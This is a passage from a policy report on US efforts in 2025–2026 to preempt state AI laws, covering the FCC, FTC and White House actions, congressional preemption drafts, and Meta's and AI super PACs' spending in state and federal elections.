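The FCC regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, and Congress has never given it authority over AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could not block all state net neutrality rules after saying it lacked the power to impose such rules itself. The same reasoning would be a serious obstacle to an FCC standard that overrides state AI laws. Defenders of the order can say that it only requires the FCC to decide whether to adopt a standard, and that the commission could conclude it lacks the power. The FCC must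 begin that process within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list, which the department had not done as of April.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made more progress. It had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Suppose an AI system scores job applicants accurately, and the scores differ on average between men and women. The argument for preemption is that if a state law makes the developer adjust the scores, they become less accurate, and selling them as accurate deceives the customer. Because the developer could not obey both laws, the federal law would override the state one.

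This is a real form of implied preemption, but it fits few actual laws. Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care against discrimination and did not order anyone to publish false scores. A developer could also avoid deception by telling customers about the adjustment.

The FTC missed its March deadline too. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had repealed the law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, commented that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

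EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot do so by itself. A company could still make the FTC's argument in court, and a judge might find it persuasive but would not have to defer to the agency. Broadband Breakfast reported that the statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### Phone calls to Republican states

The White House also lobbied state legislators, which it needs no legal authority to do. In February 2026 it told Republican leaders in Utah's Senate that it opposed House Bill 286 and thought the bill could not be fixed. The bill, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It did not pass that session. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an AI bill of rights with protections for children who use chatbots. The state Senate passed it, but the House did not take it up in the regular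 session.

Axios described the White House's calls to legislators as an improvised, "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy, but the calls may have been more effective than anything in the executive order. A Republican legislator in Utah has more reason to fear a hostile White House than a broadband rule that the government has not written, and a court has nothing to review if a bill dies in committee.

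The national effect is hard to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws that year by about midyear. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the number of laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 38 states at the same point in 2025. But the two counts may use different definitions of an AI law, and four legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

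### What the 2026 proposals would override

Finally, the order called for a recommendation that Congress preempt state AI laws. The president has undisputed constitutional power to recommend legislation. Under the order, the recommendation must not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the White House proposes to Congress, and do not stop the Justice Department from suing over state laws on those subjects.

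The White House published its four-page framework on 20 March 2026. It proposed that states should not regulate AI development or punish developers for what other people do with their models. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud. The framework set no end date for preemption and opposed a new federal AI regulator, so few federal obligations would replace the state ones that companies lost. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Even some Republicans would have had trouble with it, and Axios thought Republicans would struggle to write a bill that included everything the White House wanted and could still attract Democrats.

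Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, published her own draft the same month. It would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, again without an end date, but she asked for much more in return, including a duty of care for AI developers and the federal rules on children's online safety that she had wanted before any preemption. The package took on so many disputes with technology companies that it was unlikely to pass quickly.

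In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the year's first bipartisan draft to combine preemption with federal rules for frontier models. Their Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on how businesses use AI would mostly survive. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bill could override several state laws on developers, including the three frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois.

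In exchange, the draft would create federal requirements for frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, judged these to be the draft's most important provisions for many companies. The draft would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The text, posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), also covers more distant matters, such as retraining workers and helping the people who maintain critical open-source software.

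LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. That criticism seems right. Three years is much shorter than ten, but Congress has extended a temporary ban on state action before, with internet taxes. If the federal rules turned out weak, states could do nothing about it in the meantime.

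Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more precise. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the main subject of the California and New York laws. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. The bill would give an AI company worried about frontier regulation most of what it wanted, but would do almost nothing for a bank worried about Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

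By September, dozens of AI bills were before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Much narrower bills had also stalled. A bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them had passed the Senate in January, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no further progress by August.

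Trahan has since gone further than the FRONTIER Act to protect state laws. In an outline published on 19 November, she called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. States with strict laws would avoid most of the drawbacks of preemption, however long it lasted.

Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is plainly stricter than California's, but a state law that requires an annual audit is harder to compare with a federal law that requires a more thorough one every two years. Companies would probably take such questions to court.

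None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in a House that Democrats control. Federal minimum rules that states could exceed should be easier to pass there than limits they could not exceed. But minimum rules would leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws they have been complaining about. They would also need the signature of Trump, who demanded in his order a single standard in place of "50 discordant State ones".

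## How does Meta's spending on state elections fit the push for preemption?

Meta wants the federal government to override state AI laws, but it has mostly let trade associations ask for this. Its own election groups work only in state and local races, whose winners have no vote on federal preemption. The most likely reason for the spending is that Meta would need friendly state governments even if preemption passed. Recent federal proposals would leave states in charge of data centres and children's online safety, both of which matter to Meta.

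### What Meta has asked for

In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, Meta warned that differing state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. Uber and JPMorgan Chase went further and called for federal preemption. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, most of Meta's submission defended open models, which anyone can download, so state law doesn't seem to have been the company's main worry at the time.

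Meta's interest became clearer in June, when the ten-year moratorium reached the Senate. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for large technology companies were pressing senators to pass it. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied on behalf of members including Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider noted that none of the four companies would comment.

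A trade association's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants, and INCOMPAS also represents energy companies and law firms. But a week later, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described the ban as a top priority for Meta. It also explained that Meta had been silent because companies had largely left the lobbying to groups such as INCOMPAS and the Chamber of Commerce.

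Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Meta listed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained the moratorium, and "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence". It did not mention the moratorium itself, and companies don't have to say on the form which side they took. Meta listed the act under computer industry issues and not under taxes, although it was mainly a tax and spending bill, which suggests that Meta's lobbyists were interested in its technology provisions. Brian Rice, whose statement launched the American Technology Excellence Project that September, was one of those lobbyists.

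The lobbying continued after the Senate's vote in July. By late August, Meta, OpenAI and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). That total covers every subject Meta lobbied on, so it doesn't show how much went towards preemption.

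### Leading the Future and Public First

Spending by Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, is easier to connect to preemption. The network launched with about $100 million in August 2025, a month before Meta's group. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium.

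Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It spends heavily on races for Congress, the only body that can pass such a rulebook. Its work isn't entirely separate from Meta's, because it also planned to work at state level, starting with New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. But a donor whose main goal was preemption would have had more reason to give to Leading the Future than to a group that stays out of congressional races.

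Public First, a rival network, formed some months later to counter Leading the Future and favours stronger safeguards. It has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

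### Why would Meta pay for state races?

Early coverage mostly treated Meta's spending on state elections as a substitute for preemption. Datamation's *Meta Launches AI Super PAC to Fight Regulation Laws* described companies turning to state politics after preemption failed. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that statehouses had replaced Washington as the place where companies could influence AI policy.

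Meta launched its group less than three months after the Senate vote, so the group could have been a response to it. But Meta's spending on state elections added to its federal lobbying rather than replacing it. Meta was still lobbying in Washington in August, and PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reported that the industry's lobbyists were trying to attach the ban to later bills.

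The state spending may serve the same goal as the push for preemption. Meta makes the same complaint about a "patchwork" at both the state and federal levels, and a legislature that votes down AI bills gives the company part of what it would get from preemption. State politicians can also influence Congress. Legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium, and officials who owed their seats partly to Meta might be less willing to sign another letter of protest. But Meta has backed far too few candidates to change that opposition much.

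The two efforts also work against each other. The case for preemption depends on there being a patchwork of state laws, so every AI bill that Meta's allies defeat in a statehouse weakens that case in Congress. Rice's launch statement, which PYMNTS printed, also fits this explanation poorly. He described state lawmakers as "uniquely positioned to ensure that America remains a global technology leader", which is odd praise from a company trying to take away their power over AI. But Meta was about to spend millions on state candidates, so it had good reason to be polite. It may simply want allies in the states in case Congress never acts.

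Meta's interest in state policy beyond AI explains more of its election spending. Its group also seeks parental control over children's apps, and Meta's 2025 lobbying disclosure listed the App Store Accountability Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and a children's privacy bill alongside its conversations about AI. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, links the technology industry's 2026 political spending to major court defeats in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Those defeats might have encouraged Meta to keep spending, but they came in 2026 and cannot explain why it created the group in 2025.

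Meta's other large interest in state politics is data centres. Anastasakos reported that Meta's groups backed primary candidates particularly in states considering AI legislation or a moratorium on data centres. In California, technology companies tried to shape half a dozen data-centre bills as well as AI regulation, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026), and Meta's lobbying there reached a record in 2025.

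Preemption would do little for Meta on either subject. President Trump's executive order exempts most state rules on both from the preemption it recommends, and the FRONTIER Act would not preempt them either. Meta could therefore still face hostile state legislatures on both subjects, even if Congress gave it everything it wants on AI.

AI laws were clearly part of the motive too, since Meta gave them as its main public reason for creating the group. Outsiders can't tell how much of the money went towards each goal, because the same legislators vote on all of these issues.

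### Texas

The Texas spending gives some support to the data-centre explanation. Forge the Future Project, Meta's Republican arm, spent more than $1.2 million there before the March 2026 primary, including about $495,000 to support Kelly Hancock for comptroller, according to Waltens. The comptroller collects the state's taxes and has no vote on AI bills, but does decide which data centres qualify for a state sales tax exemption. Meta has been building data centres in Texas for years.

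Meta's largest known spending in Texas supported Hancock, who was already acting comptroller but lost the primary to Don Huffines, a former state senator.

Most of the rest went to support three candidates for the state Senate: about $194,000 for Trent Ashby, $174,000 for David Cook and $152,000 for Brett Ligon. Roughly $215,000 went to support eight House incumbents, from just under $9,000 for Janie Lopez to nearly $38,000 each for Cole Hefner and Cody Harris. Almost all the money passed through FP1 Strategies, a consulting firm in Virginia, and paid for digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

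The $495,000 was probably meant to win a race. The smaller sums for House incumbents, which averaged $27,000, were more likely meant to earn some goodwill from legislators who expected to return anyway. That goodwill could be useful because Texas legislators are expected to take up AI and data centres again in their next session.

### Illinois and other states

In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's Democratic arm, spent about $750,000 on four state House primaries, an average of just under $190,000 each. Outside money is most likely to decide a race that is close, and the prominent Democratic state House primaries were not close. In six that The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results* covered, the winners' leads over their nearest rivals in near-final counts ranged from 14 points (Demi Palecek, 42% to 28% in the 13th District) to 30 points (Maria Peterson, 65% to 35% in the 52nd).

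The $190,000 could have produced the wide margin, but it would have had to change a lot of votes. The close Democratic contest was for the state Senate's 9th District, which Patrick Hanley won by about 1,200 votes.

The two arms spent only about $100,000 outside Texas and Illinois between January and March, so any other money Meta spent on candidates in other states came later or from a different group.

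### California

Meta spent money in California through two channels. The first is its own committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to Anastasakos. Backing a candidate for governor makes sense for a company worried about AI laws, because the governor can veto bills the legislature passes.

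The second is California Leads, an independent group that gets most of its money from Meta and Google. Wolffe (2026) reported in *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* that the group spent $17 million on legislative races, backing moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Only part of that money came from Meta.

A third group, Grow California, spent $24 million on the same kind of candidate. Its main donors are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, so its results should not be attributed to Meta. Grow California and California Leads together accounted for 30% of independent spending on legislative races. That implies a total of about $137 million, of which California Leads spent roughly an eighth.

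The race for Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, is the clearest case of this money changing a result. In April 2026 Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had endorsements from the California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her campaign's polls showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, a city councilmember from Cerritos. The top two candidates in a California primary advance to the November election, whatever their party.

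Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen supplied most of the money. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. Two cardrooms, which are local gambling businesses, spent $500,000 supporting Briceño, so outside spending on Pulido's side was about 18 times that on hers. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November.

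Briceño told Wolffe that the money was "absolutely" the reason. Her explanation is believable, even though a losing candidate has an obvious motive to believe it and campaign polls tend to favor the campaign that pays for them. Few voters know much about Assembly candidates in April, so two months of advertising at that scale could easily reverse a lead. The result's connection to AI is much less clear, because Airbnb has its own disputes with legislators over short-term rentals and nobody has shown how much of the $9.2 million came from Meta.

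### What can a win prove?

At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats in the California legislature. The new technology-funded groups saw almost all their favoured candidates win, but they mostly did so by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts, according to political analysts cited in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026).

In a safe Democratic district, the Democrat will almost certainly win in November with or without Meta's help, so any effect of the money comes in the primary. Counting November victories therefore makes the spending look more effective than it was, as does counting wins by the Texas incumbents. A fairer count would include only races the candidate could plausibly have lost.

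Heavy spending sometimes failed in those contests too. Jackie Elward, a progressive on the Rohnert Park City Council, won Assembly District 12 even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent. Meta did not pay for that campaign, but the race shows that heavy outside spending can itself become a campaign issue. Elward told voters that billionaires should have no part in the race, though voters may have supported her for other reasons.

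Results like these are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI. An industry's political groups usually advertise on whatever subject will move voters. In 2024, for example, the cryptocurrency industry's groups ran advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency. A voter who chose a candidate after seeing an advertisement about housing or crime has expressed no opinion on state AI laws. The winner hasn't necessarily promised Meta anything either. Meta says it expects nothing in return for its campaign contributions, but any company would have to say this because trading money for a vote is a crime. Meta can still hope that the candidates it supported already agree with it.

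The votes these legislators cast in 2027 will be better evidence of the spending's effect than their victories. If they oppose AI bills more often than similar colleagues whom Meta did not support, the company at least chose its candidates well. Showing that the money changed the law would be harder, because a bill would have to fail by so few votes that Meta's candidates made the difference.

### The federal races in November

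AI groups did worse in federal races. Their super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

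Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. If Republicans backed by the pro-safeguards side also lost, the national swing against their party probably mattered more than their AI donors. The evidence on data centres is stronger because people voted on those directly, opposing them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

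Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, including more than $20 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally by defeating him.

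Several donors then pulled back. Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meta had already taken back $25 million from its own groups in July and August. It may have been reacting to the same public anger over data centres, or simply to the election calendar. Most primaries were over by the end of August, and a company that mainly backs candidates in safe seats has much less reason to spend in the autumn.
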